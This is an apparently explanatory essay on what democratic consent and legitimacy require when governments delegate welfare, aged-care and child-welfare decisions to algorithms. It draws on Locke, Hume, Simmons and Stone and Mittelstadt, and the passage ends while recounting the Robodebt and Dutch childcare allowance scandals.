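# What Real Public Consent to Delegating Government Decisions to Algorithms Requires

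## What does a government hand over when it uses an algorithm to decide?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps make, a decision about a person. Some are points tables that a clerk could work through by hand. Others are machine-learning models, which find patterns in thousands of past cases and apply them to new ones. Governments use both to set the level of a care package, rank people on a housing list, estimate whether a defendant will return to court, and pick out benefit claims that may be wrong.

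A government that uses an algorithm to decide is delegating, which means handing all or part of a decision to another agent or system while keeping the right to take it back. Political scientists study delegation through principal-agent theory, in which a principal hands a task to an agent. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, extend the theory to software. They point out that a program has no interests of its own, but skewed data or a badly defined objective can still make its output differ from what the principal wanted, and officials often cannot see how the program reached a result. They also suggest that the ultimate principal is the public, which lives with the consequences.

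How much a government hands over varies widely, and a system's official description does not always reflect the amount accurately.

### Three arrangements

At one end, the system makes the decision. Since November 2025, older Australians who want government-funded care at home have been assessed with the Integrated Assessment Tool. An assessor interviews the person and enters answers about mobility, cognition and daily living. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* explains that the tool turns these answers into scores and applies rules to sort people. The result determines how much care the government will fund, and an assessor who thinks it is clinically wrong cannot change it. Liao reports in an account for families that early health department guidance promised assessors an override, but the function was removed before the tool went live. The Medical Republic's *What are human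 assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the decision to drop it was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget.

A government can hand a decision to an algorithm even when a human formally makes it. In internal emails from Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), officials noted that an "assessment delegate" makes the classification decision under the Aged Care Act, but must follow the methods that the rules prescribe. The minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input; it relies on" it, in a reply quoted in Egan's *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (2026). That is true, but supplying the input to a decision is different from making it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in October 2026 that the law gives assessors no authority to substitute their own result, as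 EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. South Africa also used automated vetting, for applicants to a relief grant it launched in 2020. Its High Court found the vetting unconstitutional, and the government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

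In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm helps child welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to send for investigation. The county holds hundreds of pieces of data on the families involved, too many to read during a call. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has combined them into a risk score, which estimates how likely the children are to suffer serious welfare problems in the following months. The worker sees the score and makes the decision, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes guidelines that strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores. The workers' remaining discretion seems to matter, because a study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found racial bias in the decisions the tool would have made alone and found that workers reduced it by overriding the tool.

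Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to choose which requests for benefit advances its employees check. People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for those out of work or on low pay, can ask for an advance to cover bills before their first payment. The model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent and refers the high-risk ones to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee sees no score and, because DWP mixes in a control group of other requests, does not know whether the model chose a particular case. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in Britain's public register of automated decision systems in government, describes this process.

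Hiding the score is a sensible precaution against employees deferring to it, but it protects only the final decision, after the model has already chosen who faces scrutiny. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025, found that the model referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals. Employees then declined about the same proportion of referrals in both groups, so honest non-UK applicants were checked needlessly more than twice as often as honest UK applicants. The check typically delayed them by only a day, but they had asked for money early because they needed it. DWP is now testing a model that would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, and it has again said that staff will make all decisions, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports.

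### The choices inside the system

Before any of this software can run, somebody has to settle several questions that the law behind the programme usually leaves open.

One choice a government hands over is what to predict. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) illustrates this with hiring. A manager can say she wants "good workers", but the people who build a hiring algorithm need an outcome that exists in the data, such as sales or length of service. Predicting "fraud" also requires a recorded outcome. DWP trains its model on the outcomes of past requests for advances, and it counts a referral as correct when an employee refuses payment. The model therefore picks out requests that resemble those officials refused before, so it detects fraud only to the extent that the officials were right.

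Choosing which data a tool uses is also a substantive decision, because it affects whom the tool has information about. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of the Allegheny project's official documents, reports that presenters at community meetings reassured residents that the tool used only data the county already collected and owned. That is a fine answer to a worry about new surveillance, but a county has more records on a family that relies on public services than on one that pays for services privately.

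Every system also makes two kinds of mistake, and its builders have to decide which is worse. A false positive is a person the system flags who does not have the trait it looks for, and a false negative is a person who has the trait but whom the system misses. In child welfare, false positives can separate families unjustly and false negatives can end in a child's death (*AI Mismatches*, 2025). More data cannot settle how many mistakes of one kind are acceptable to prevent one of the other. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) likewise argues that the right balance in predicting reoffending depends on contested judgements about what prison does to people and what crime does to neighbours, which reasonable people weigh differently.

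The threshold is the score above which officials treat a person differently. Sometimes nobody chooses it, and it falls wherever the money runs out. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analyses systems that rank people for scarce help and serve them from the top down until the budget is spent. In an invented example, a city has 100 supported flats, 80 people in its highest-need category and 40 in the next. All 80 get a flat, and the 40 share the remaining 20, so each has a 50% chance. If ten more people join the top category, that chance drops to 25%, although nothing about the 40 has changed. Anyone ranked lower has no chance in either case. The city could instead reserve a fixed share of flats for each category, which would spare the lower groups a sudden cut-off but leave some of the neediest without a home. Even with a more accurate model,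 the city would still have to choose between these schemes.

DWP chose the fairness test for its own model, assessed the results and decided how to respond to a failure. It treats a result as good when a group that the model refers more often also has referrals that are more often correct, so a group can be checked much more than others and still pass. The model failed this test for claimants aged 55 to 65, because it referred them at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, while their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. DWP promised to retrain the model, but judged that there were "minimal concerns" of unfair treatment and kept using it in the meantime.

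Who makes such choices depends mostly on who builds the system. DWP lists no outside party for the advances model, so agency staff made them there. Allegheny County hired outside developers through a competitive procurement, and their design decisions amount to policy choices outside democratic oversight, according to research cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*. The county did consult department staff and leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, according to the official evaluation cited in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, but that list does not include families under investigation. With a commercial product, the developer may have made the choices before the government took an interest. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the state in effect gave Northpointe, the company behind a risk score that American courts use, some influence over who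 stays in jail before trial. Contractors can also supply a tool's inputs. Australia awarded $1.5 billion in five-year contracts for aged care assessments, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, so the answers that go into the tool often come from people outside the government.

### A threshold in numbers

An invented example shows how much one of these settings can affect decisions. A benefits agency receives 10,000 applications, of which 500 contain real errors. A model scores every application, and the agency has enough staff to investigate either the 1,000 or the 2,000 highest-scoring applications.

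| | Flag the top 1,000 | Flag the top 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 250 | 350 |
| Errors missed | 250 | 150 |
| People investigated wrongly | 750 | 1,650 |
| Share of investigations that find an error | 25% | 17.5% |

Both columns describe the same model and the same applicants, and an agency could truthfully report that the tool is effective in either case. Flagging 1,000 applications finds five times as many errors as picking 1,000 at random, which would find about 50. Flagging 2,000 finds three and a half times as many as picking 2,000 at random, which would find about 100.

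The difference is the second thousand investigations, which find 100 more errors and put 900 more people through an investigation for nothing. Suppose each error found saves the agency £500 and each investigation costs it £40. The second thousand then saves £50,000 and costs £40,000, so it is worthwhile on the agency's accounts alone. But if the lost hours and worry are valued at £20 for each person wrongly investigated, they add £18,000 to the costs, and the agency should stop at 1,000. The answer changes at about £11 per person. A data scientist can calculate that threshold but has no special standing to say whether the burden on each person is worth more or less. Choosing between the two columns is a policy decision, but it will probably reach the agency's leadership as a technical setting, if it reaches them at all.

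The invented rates are close to real ones. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports that when DWP reviewed existing Universal Credit claims in 2024–25, it found 20% of them incorrect, against the 24% it had expected, so four in five reviews found nothing wrong. Outsiders cannot complete the table for the advances model. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department told Parliament its staff had rejected around 7,000 requests identified by the model over three years, saving less than £5 million. The 7,000 rejections correspond to the top row of the table. The row for people investigated wrongly is blank because the department withholds the scale of the model's use, under an exemption for information that could help criminals, and its register entry does not state the threshold.

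### What consent would have to cover

Consent is agreement that is informed, voluntary, specific and revocable. We can test what each condition requires by considering a person who asks the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance.

Agreement is informed when people know enough about a proposal to reach a considered decision. Stone and Mittelstadt take this condition from the ethics of medical experiments and argue that, for software, it includes knowing about the training data, how the system fits into the wider process, and the likely results for the person concerned. Claimants can learn little more from DWP's privacy policy than that the department may use artificial intelligence on their data to detect fraud.

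Consent is voluntary when there is a reasonable alternative to saying yes. Someone who cannot pay her rent until her first benefit payment arrives has no other benefits department to apply to.

Specific agreement covers only the stated use. If a claimant accepted a fraud check on advances, that would not mean they had accepted a model that selects existing claims for review, even if the same department ran both for the same general purpose.

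Agreement is revocable if people can withdraw it and the system then actually stops. Withdrawal can fail even if no one refuses to honour it. Wuttke and colleagues warn that once software has replaced human expertise, lost skills and sunk costs make a delegation hard to reverse, even when the contract allows it.

All four conditions most naturally fit individual consent, the kind a patient gives a surgeon. Most of the systems above could not work if they required it. A fraud check that anyone may decline will not catch people who intend to cheat, and a parent under suspicion cannot be allowed to veto the use of the hotline's screening tool. A government could instead seek collective consent, in which a public agrees, through some procedure, to an arrangement that also binds the members who said no.

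Collective consent is easily confused with acceptance and authorisation. Acceptance, which a survey can measure, is people's belief that a system is rightful, or merely their willingness to put up with it. Authorisation is a decision to allow a system to be used for a stated purpose, made by a body entitled to make it. A legislature may authorise a tool that most voters dislike, and people may put up with a tool that no one authorised. In either case, the tool may work well or badly. Political philosophers disagree about whether a public can consent at all in a sense that gives officials a moral right to the power they use.

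## Can a whole public consent, and is consent the right test?

The classic argument that a whole public can consent to its government is John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke starts from people who are naturally free and equal, so nobody may rule another person without that person's agreement. He then explains in two stages how a government can bind people who disagree with it. Individuals first agree, one by one, to form a community. After that the majority decides for everyone, because a single body has to move one way and unanimity is "next to impossible ever to be had" when people fall ill, have work to do and want different things. Someone who opposes a law must still obey it, because she agreed to accept the majority's decisions when she joined.

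The argument then depends on whether people have agreed to join the society. Naturalised citizens swear an oath, but most people have never promised their government anything. Locke answers that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, whether by owning land, lodging for a week or "barely travelling freely on the highway", gives tacit consent to obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. In his view, though, only an express promise makes someone a member of the society, which living quietly under its laws does not, and a person who has made that promise can almost never take it back. Read strictly, the theory gives most native-born residents the same status as long-staying foreigners, who must obey the laws but may leave.

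Locke argues that the people as a whole can revoke a legislature's power. The legislature holds that power in trust for a purpose, and if it neglects or opposes that purpose, the power returns to the people. He expected this to be rare, because he thought people put up with serious mistakes and many bad laws until a long run of abuses convinces them that their rulers mean them harm. He also held that the people cannot use their power to revoke until the government has dissolved, which makes it useless against a faulty fraud-detection model. The idea of a trust still works on a smaller scale if a public can lend a department one power for one purpose and take it back without dissolving the government.

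Locke also argued that a legislature cannot pass its lawmaking to anyone else, because the people authorised it "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". Modern parliaments routinely let ministers and agencies write detailed rules, and few people would now apply Locke's limit strictly. But if choosing a threshold is a policy decision, a contractor that chooses it is making policy without having been elected to do so.

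### The passenger who wakes at sea

The most famous reply to Locke is Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748). Hume called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation a government could have, but he thought almost no government had ever had it. Most began in conquest or usurpation. Even in the English Revolution of 1688, he pointed out, a majority of seven hundred men changed the succession for nearly ten million people. In democratic Athens, if we count women, slaves and foreigners, fewer than a tenth of those who had to obey the laws had voted for them.

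Hume also rejected the argument that people tacitly consent to a government by staying in the country. Staying can express a choice only if a person believes they have one, and a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages cannot realistically leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. Remaining on board does not show that this man freely accepts the captain's authority.

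The philosopher A. John Simmons has done the most to press this objection. He accepts that silence is sometimes consent. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* retells his example of a company chairman who announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday at eight, asks for objections and hears none. The silent members have agreed because, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they faced a clear choice without coercion. Residents of a country face no such choice. Nobody asks them a question or gives them a date by which to answer, and they can decline only by emigrating. Simmons (1999) observes in *Justification and Legitimacy* that most of us did not choose the state we live in, and that almost none of us chose to live in a state at all.

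Someone who asks DWP for a benefit advance is much more like the passenger than the board member. She can avoid DWP's fraud model only by going without the money, so her application isn't evidence that she agrees to the model.

*Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) defends tacit consent by defining it as the absence of active dissent instead of basing it on residence. This removes the problem of emigration, because people can protest without leaving. But the definition fits automated decisions poorly, since people do not protest against a system they have never heard of.

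Another defence of public consent relies on what people would agree to, rather than what they have agreed to. The Routledge encyclopedia distinguishes three versions: what fully rational people would accept, what real people would have accepted if pressed, and what real people would have accepted if they had been able to answer. It finds that only the last seems to justify anything by consent. A surgeon relies on it when she operates on an unconscious casualty, but a government can ask the public whether it agrees. A minister who claims that any reasonable person would accept a fraud check is arguing that the check is reasonable, which may be true but does not mean anyone has agreed to it.

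For Simmons, a type of state is justified if it is morally acceptable and better than having no state, whereas a particular state's legitimacy depends on its actual history with the people it governs. He takes an example from Robert Nozick's theory, in which the only justified state is a minimal one that protects people and does little else. If outsiders imposed such a state by force, it would be the right type of state but would have no special right to rule. Likewise, a department might build an excellent model but have no right to use it.

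Hume rejected consent as the basis for obeying government and wrote that we should obey "because society could not otherwise subsist". He thought a promise to obey adds nothing to this, because we keep promises for the same reason. I find this argument for having a government hard to answer, but it does not justify delegating decisions to a particular piece of software.

Society would survive if DWP's employees chose for themselves which advance requests to check, or picked them at random. Hume thought the general duty to obey was much firmer than the case for any particular ruler or form of government. A department therefore needs some other basis for its right to use the system it has chosen.

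### Who decides, how, and to what end

To find that basis, Stone and Mittelstadt start with the philosopher Seth Lazar, who separates the questions of whether the right person holds power, whether that person uses it in the right way, and whether it serves acceptable ends. Legitimacy concerns the first question. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness mostly concern the second, but Stone and Mittelstadt complain that much research on automated decisions treats them as if they settled the first as well.

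Their main example is a careful investor with an excellent record whose friend spends on impulse and likes risky bets. The investor would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, and would do it kindly and fairly, but still has no right to take it over. Good results can sometimes make it acceptable to use power that nobody was entitled to hold. Apartheid South Africa's enforcement of its law against murder was acceptable for this reason, but it did not make the regime legitimate.

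The example of the friend's money is persuasive evidence that competence is not enough. But it is easier than the public cases, because the money belongs to the friend and we already know who should decide. No individual owns the decision about how strictly a country checks benefit claims, and somebody has to make it for everyone. The example therefore doesn't establish what a government needs besides competence.

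Public approval is one possible test of legitimacy, since social scientists, following Max Weber, often call an institution legitimate if people believe that it is. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that someone who calls police facial recognition illegitimate is making a claim about the practice itself, and a poll showing that most people like it would not prove her wrong. People can also be wrong about an institution, as they were about Enron and Volkswagen before the scandals broke. Automated systems make such mistakes more likely, because software looks objective, companies keep its workings secret, and people stop questioning things they use every day.

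Acceptance still matters. *Legitimacy as Affirmation* argues that it has more moral weight than most philosophers allow, because citizens who affirm a state in effect license it to use force against them. Even on that view, it would be odd to extend the licence to a system they know nothing about. Stone and Mittelstadt see practical value in acceptance, because a decision-maker who needs public support has to respond when it falls. Surveys can detect a fall in support, but they cannot show that anyone had the right to start using the system.

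### Three ways to earn the right

Stone and Mittelstadt then test three possible sources of legitimacy, starting with individual consent. Consent fails in most high-stakes uses, partly because people often do not know that a system exists and would struggle to understand it if they did. Better disclosure could fix some of that, but the lack of alternatives is harder to fix. There may be only one provider, as for a defendant in court, or every provider may use similar software. An alternative may also exist but be out of reach, such as a school without algorithmic admissions on the far side of a city.

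Poorer people have fewer alternatives, so a consent test will classify more of the systems used on them as illegitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt treat this as a problem with the test, but the result could equally be correct. They conclude that individual consent can work at best for low-risk uses, where going without is a reasonable option.

The second source is John Rawls's idea of public reason. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. People who defend those essentials must be able to justify them with widely shared beliefs, common sense and uncontroversial science, without relying on a particular religion or philosophy. Reuben Binns proposed in 2018 that such reasons could also resolve disagreements between those who run algorithms and those subject to them.

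Stone and Mittelstadt object that this asks too much of public reason. Rawls designed it for basic rights and institutions, where agreement is most likely, and he noted that most political questions are about other things. The invented benefits agency, for example, must choose between 1,000 investigations and 2,000. The higher number would catch more errors but trouble more innocent people, and reasonable people could defend either choice with reasons that everyone understands. Public reason would rule out a threshold that officials had set to harass a minority, but it cannot settle which of these two numbers is right.

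They allow two exceptions. Some systems may become so central to major institutions that they raise constitutional questions, as Iason Gabriel has argued. Some groups, such as members of a profession, may also share enough beliefs to settle the details.

The third source, democratic authorisation, does not require people to agree. Any collective decision will override somebody, and on this view the problem arises when some people have more power over the outcome than others. Democracy avoids this by giving each citizen equal influence. Stone and Mittelstadt defend this view against three doubts.

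One objection is that millions of people cannot vote on every algorithmic system, and electing representatives gives those representatives more influence than everyone else. A reply that draws on the philosopher Niko Kolodny is that institutions can narrow this gap in influence. For that, voters need free elections, clear policy proposals, enough information to judge them, and ways to contest what their representatives do afterwards.

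Another objection is that the public lacks the necessary expertise. One reply is an analogy with insurance. Legislatures and regulators decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer must hold and what discrimination is unlawful, but they do not set each customer's premium. Legislatures and regulators could likewise set limits for automated decisions and leave the technical work to experts.

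The comparison helps, but it omits the policy choices hidden in the technical work, such as where to set the threshold. If a legislature approves "the use of data analytics to reduce fraud" and leaves the rest to experts, it has authorised very little of what matters. It could instead set the maximum number of people the agency may wrongly investigate for each error it finds, and let the data scientists work out the threshold score from that.

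The last doubt is about inequality. Equal influence requires people to have roughly the resources they need to take part, and no democracy has achieved that. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect process confers some, although a very unequal one may confer none. They do not say how unequal a process must be to confer none. They also concede that democratic control does not guarantee fairer results, and that the right response to many systems is to abolish them.

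People subject to a system may have no vote. DWP's model referred non-UK nationals for checks at more than twice the rate for UK nationals, and many non-UK nationals cannot vote in a British general election. Hume's complaint about Athens applies to them. Affected people who can vote may still be a small minority that the majority is content to inconvenience.

### Two reasons to think new permission is unnecessary

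Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who criticises calls to "democratise AI", doubts that AI creates any new need for legitimation. Stone and Mittelstadt report his argument that governments use AI in institutions that were already coercive, or in ways that do not make coercion more pervasive. Benefits agencies, for example, checked claims before they had models. If Parliament gave DWP the power to investigate fraud, it is not obvious why the department should need new permission to change how it sorts its files.

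Stone and Mittelstadt accept part of this. They agree that a power that is already legitimate needs no second authorisation, and that an agency that replaces a clerk's adding-up with a spreadsheet has probably changed nothing important. They disagree about cases where the software changes who holds power over a person, or what kind of power it is. When American courts began to use a commercial risk score, a company gained influence over who stayed in jail, and judges began to rely on estimates they could not fully inspect. This test is sensible, though people will argue about marginal cases. The Australian aged-care tool would probably meet it, since an assessor cannot change the tool's result. The two sides are closer on the remedy than they first appear, since both would rather work through existing legislatures and regulators than build new bodies.

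The other reason is that good results might be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an instrumentalist theory, which treats an authority as legitimate insofar as it leads people to fulfil duties they already had. Applied loosely to software, this theory would give a system that makes better decisions than officials a better claim to make them. The argument has moral force, because a person whom a tired official wrongly refuses gains little from knowing that the official had proper authority. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, point out that a state also fails its public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives.

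But somebody has to decide what counts as a better result, as with the invented agency's two thresholds. Evidence of performance can inform that decision but cannot settle it. Even DWP's measure of success, a refusal by its own staff, was the department's choice. Engin and colleagues call ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency", and argue that a human must remain answerable for some governing decisions, however capable the software becomes.

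### The power to object, and the reasons it needs

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if that someone is kind. In his account, public power avoids this kind of domination when the people under it can effectively contest what it does, whether or not they agreed to it beforehand. Locke had a similar worry about absolute monarchs, whose subjects could take one another to court but had nobody to appeal to against the monarch.

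Contestation suits automated decisions well because it gives recourse to people who could not have refused them. An older Australian who needs care at home cannot choose a different government, but she could take a wrong classification to someone with the power to change it. However, individual appeals can miss patterns across many cases. A claimant whose advance arrives a day late has little reason to appeal, and her own case would not show her that the model refers people like her twice as often as others. Only someone with access to the whole system's results can challenge that pattern.

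People also need to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. In a democracy, an official's authority over a claimant comes from the law, and reasons show how the decision follows from that law. The law sets a rule, the official finds the facts, and the rule applied to those facts gives the result. A claimant who can follow these steps can check whether the official did what the legislature asked. When a decision relies on machine learning, it may not follow from the law in this way. A high score may mean only that a claimant's request resembles earlier ones that officials refused, which is a statistical fact about other people and does not show that she broke a rule. Often nobody can fully explain how the model produced the score.

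Human officials have hidden motives too, so the comparison should be with the reasons officials actually gave people before. The type of software also matters. In *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy*, Erman suggests that programs that follow fixed rules may be good enough for routine, low-stakes decisions if they are transparent and someone is accountable for them. She argues that a government loses democratic legitimacy if it relies entirely on machine learning for decisions that involve value judgements or have large effects on society. Fixed rules do not remove every problem, since the aged-care tool applies them to high-stakes decisions.

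### What is left of consent

Hume and Simmons are right that living in a country is not consent, and no realistic procedure will get every resident to agree to a fraud-detection model. A strict follower of Simmons would add, it seems correctly, that a majority's approval is not the consent of those who voted no. But a public can authorise a system collectively, through a procedure that gives its members a roughly equal say, and the four conditions of consent can serve as a standard for that procedure.

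To make an informed decision about DWP's advances model, Parliament would need to see how many people the model sends for checks, how many of them did nothing wrong, and which groups they come from. The decision would be voluntary only if Parliament could refuse the model and the department could still check claims, so someone would have to work out the cost of an alternative, such as random checks, before the vote. Specific approval would cover advances but not reviews of existing claims. To make the approval revocable, Parliament could set an end date and require the department to keep enough trained staff to manage without the model.

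None of this lets an individual claimant opt out, and most of the people who vote to approve the model will never be selected for a check. She therefore needs protections that do not depend on the vote: notice that a model selected her, reasons she can understand, prompt payment if the check finds nothing, and a person with the authority to overturn a wrong decision. These protections matter most for claimants who had no vote.

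## Who authorised the welfare fraud systems that failed?

When a cabinet or parliament approves a system on the public's behalf, the value of its approval depends on how well the system has been described to it. On 25 March 2015, a committee of Australia's Cabinet approved the scheme later known as Robodebt, a plan to recover overpaid benefits by matching data. The paper given to ministers did not mention the plan's central calculation, which government lawyers had already warned might be unlawful.

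Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits system and Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, all wrongly accused large numbers of people. Inquiries, auditors and courts have examined them, so it is fairly clear who approved what.

### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office records what each employer paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. According to an overview by the Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the system compared the two records and asked the person to explain any difference online. If she did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period and treated the result as her income in every fortnight.

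Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200 in that fortnight. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and receives the full $600 in each of the other 13 fortnights. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
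|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | Earned $2,000, no benefit | Earned $1,000 |
| 13 fortnights out of work | Earned nothing, received $600 | Earned $1,000, entitled to $200 |
| Debt | None | 13 × $400 = $5,200 |

The scheme also charged a 10% penalty, which brings the demand to $5,720. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, but that person would have the same annual total as this one. Averaging would also have worked if her employer had told the tax office which 13 fortnights she worked, but employers were only required to state the financial year.

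The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had matched tax data for years. Each year its staff used to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, read them, contact the recipients and, if necessary, ask employers for details. Robodebt instead made recipients disprove the tax figure, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. But the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

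In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, because the Social Security Act based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. A minute to ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that officials should develop the plan and work on the legal changes. By 3 March, the draft paper for Cabinet said that no legislation was required and, falsely, that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. The government announced the package in its May budget and expected it to save $1.7 billion over five years, but Parliament never voted on averaging.

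The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined how this happened. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The commission concluded that four other people, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions to its investigators cannot be used in a criminal trial.

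Early pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact after receiving a letter, so officials could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, the number of files it used to review in a year. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The press reported many wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, had written to the minister in December to explain why averaging produced false debts.

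Ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money and that the system had not changed. The Ombudsman investigated, but Social Services gave him a misleading account of its legal advice. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that a later minister, Stuart Robert, had defended the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right".

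Some recipients appealed and won, but that did not stop the scheme either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so few outsiders could see the pattern. In August 2018, a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the government neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it. Two recipients then took the government to the Federal Court. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without other evidence. The government announced the end of the practice that November, nearly three years after the press exposed it.

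*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment on compensation, puts the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more. The government claimed this from about 433,000 people, roughly $4,100 each, and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge noted many documented deaths connected to the debts. The scheme also failed financially, since the Royal Commission estimated that the government had spent about $971 million on it, more than it collected.

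In 2020, the government agreed to refund or cancel the debts, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). A class action settled for $112 million the following year. Evidence from the Royal Commission then allowed the claimants to allege misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or did not care whether they were. The court approved a further $475 million in June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment would be about $3,800 before deducting the $35 million the court awarded to the company that financed the case. That company has appealed over its share, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026). Services Australia's *New robodebt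 class action settlement* says fixed payments should reach people between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

### The Dutch childcare allowance

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013, it checked more applications before paying, and a machine-learning model picked the ones that looked suspect. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection agency later found the use of this indicator discriminatory for at least the period from March 2016 to October 2018.

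The model selected applications for staff to check, but the official response to any mistake they found ruined families. Under an "all or nothing" approach, a parent who had missed a signature or failed to pay part of her own contribution had to repay the whole year's allowance, although she had already spent it on childcare. Parents on the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they generally owed the most. If officials decided that a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, she had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments or risk losing her car or home.

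Officials gave that label, the tax authority's harshest accusation, to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A random check later found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. That figure includes cases in which officials had not recorded a reason or had not told the parent what it was, so some of these parents may still have made mistakes.

Other parents came under suspicion without the use of the model. A special team investigated childcare agencies, and the tax authority stopped the allowances of all parents who used a suspected agency before looking at any parent's case individually. Senior officials discussed this as a dilemma in which 80% of the parents were in the wrong and 20% were innocent, but no figures supported the ratio.

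Parliament had approved part of this when it passed the benefits law that took effect in 2005. The government's legal advisers had recommended a hardship clause to allow exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that a mass benefits system had to run like a machine, and members of parliament considered adding the clause but did not pursue it. But the law did not require the "all or nothing" approach. In 2009, the tax authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could cut an allowance to zero when a parent had not paid her contribution. He advised that it could reduce the allowance by a smaller amount and should judge each case individually, though he thought the stricter reading was "arguable". The authority chose the stricter reading, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld it for years.

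Parliament also heard an understated account of the crackdown. In 2013, after news that a Bulgarian gang had obtained benefits with fake addresses, the responsible state secretary, Frans Weekers, told members that tougher checks might make honest people wait longer for their money. He approved the special team, but later testified that he did not know it led to payments being stopped for whole groups. The tax authority received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover the same amount every year by reducing incorrect awards, which gave it a financial reason to find mistakes.

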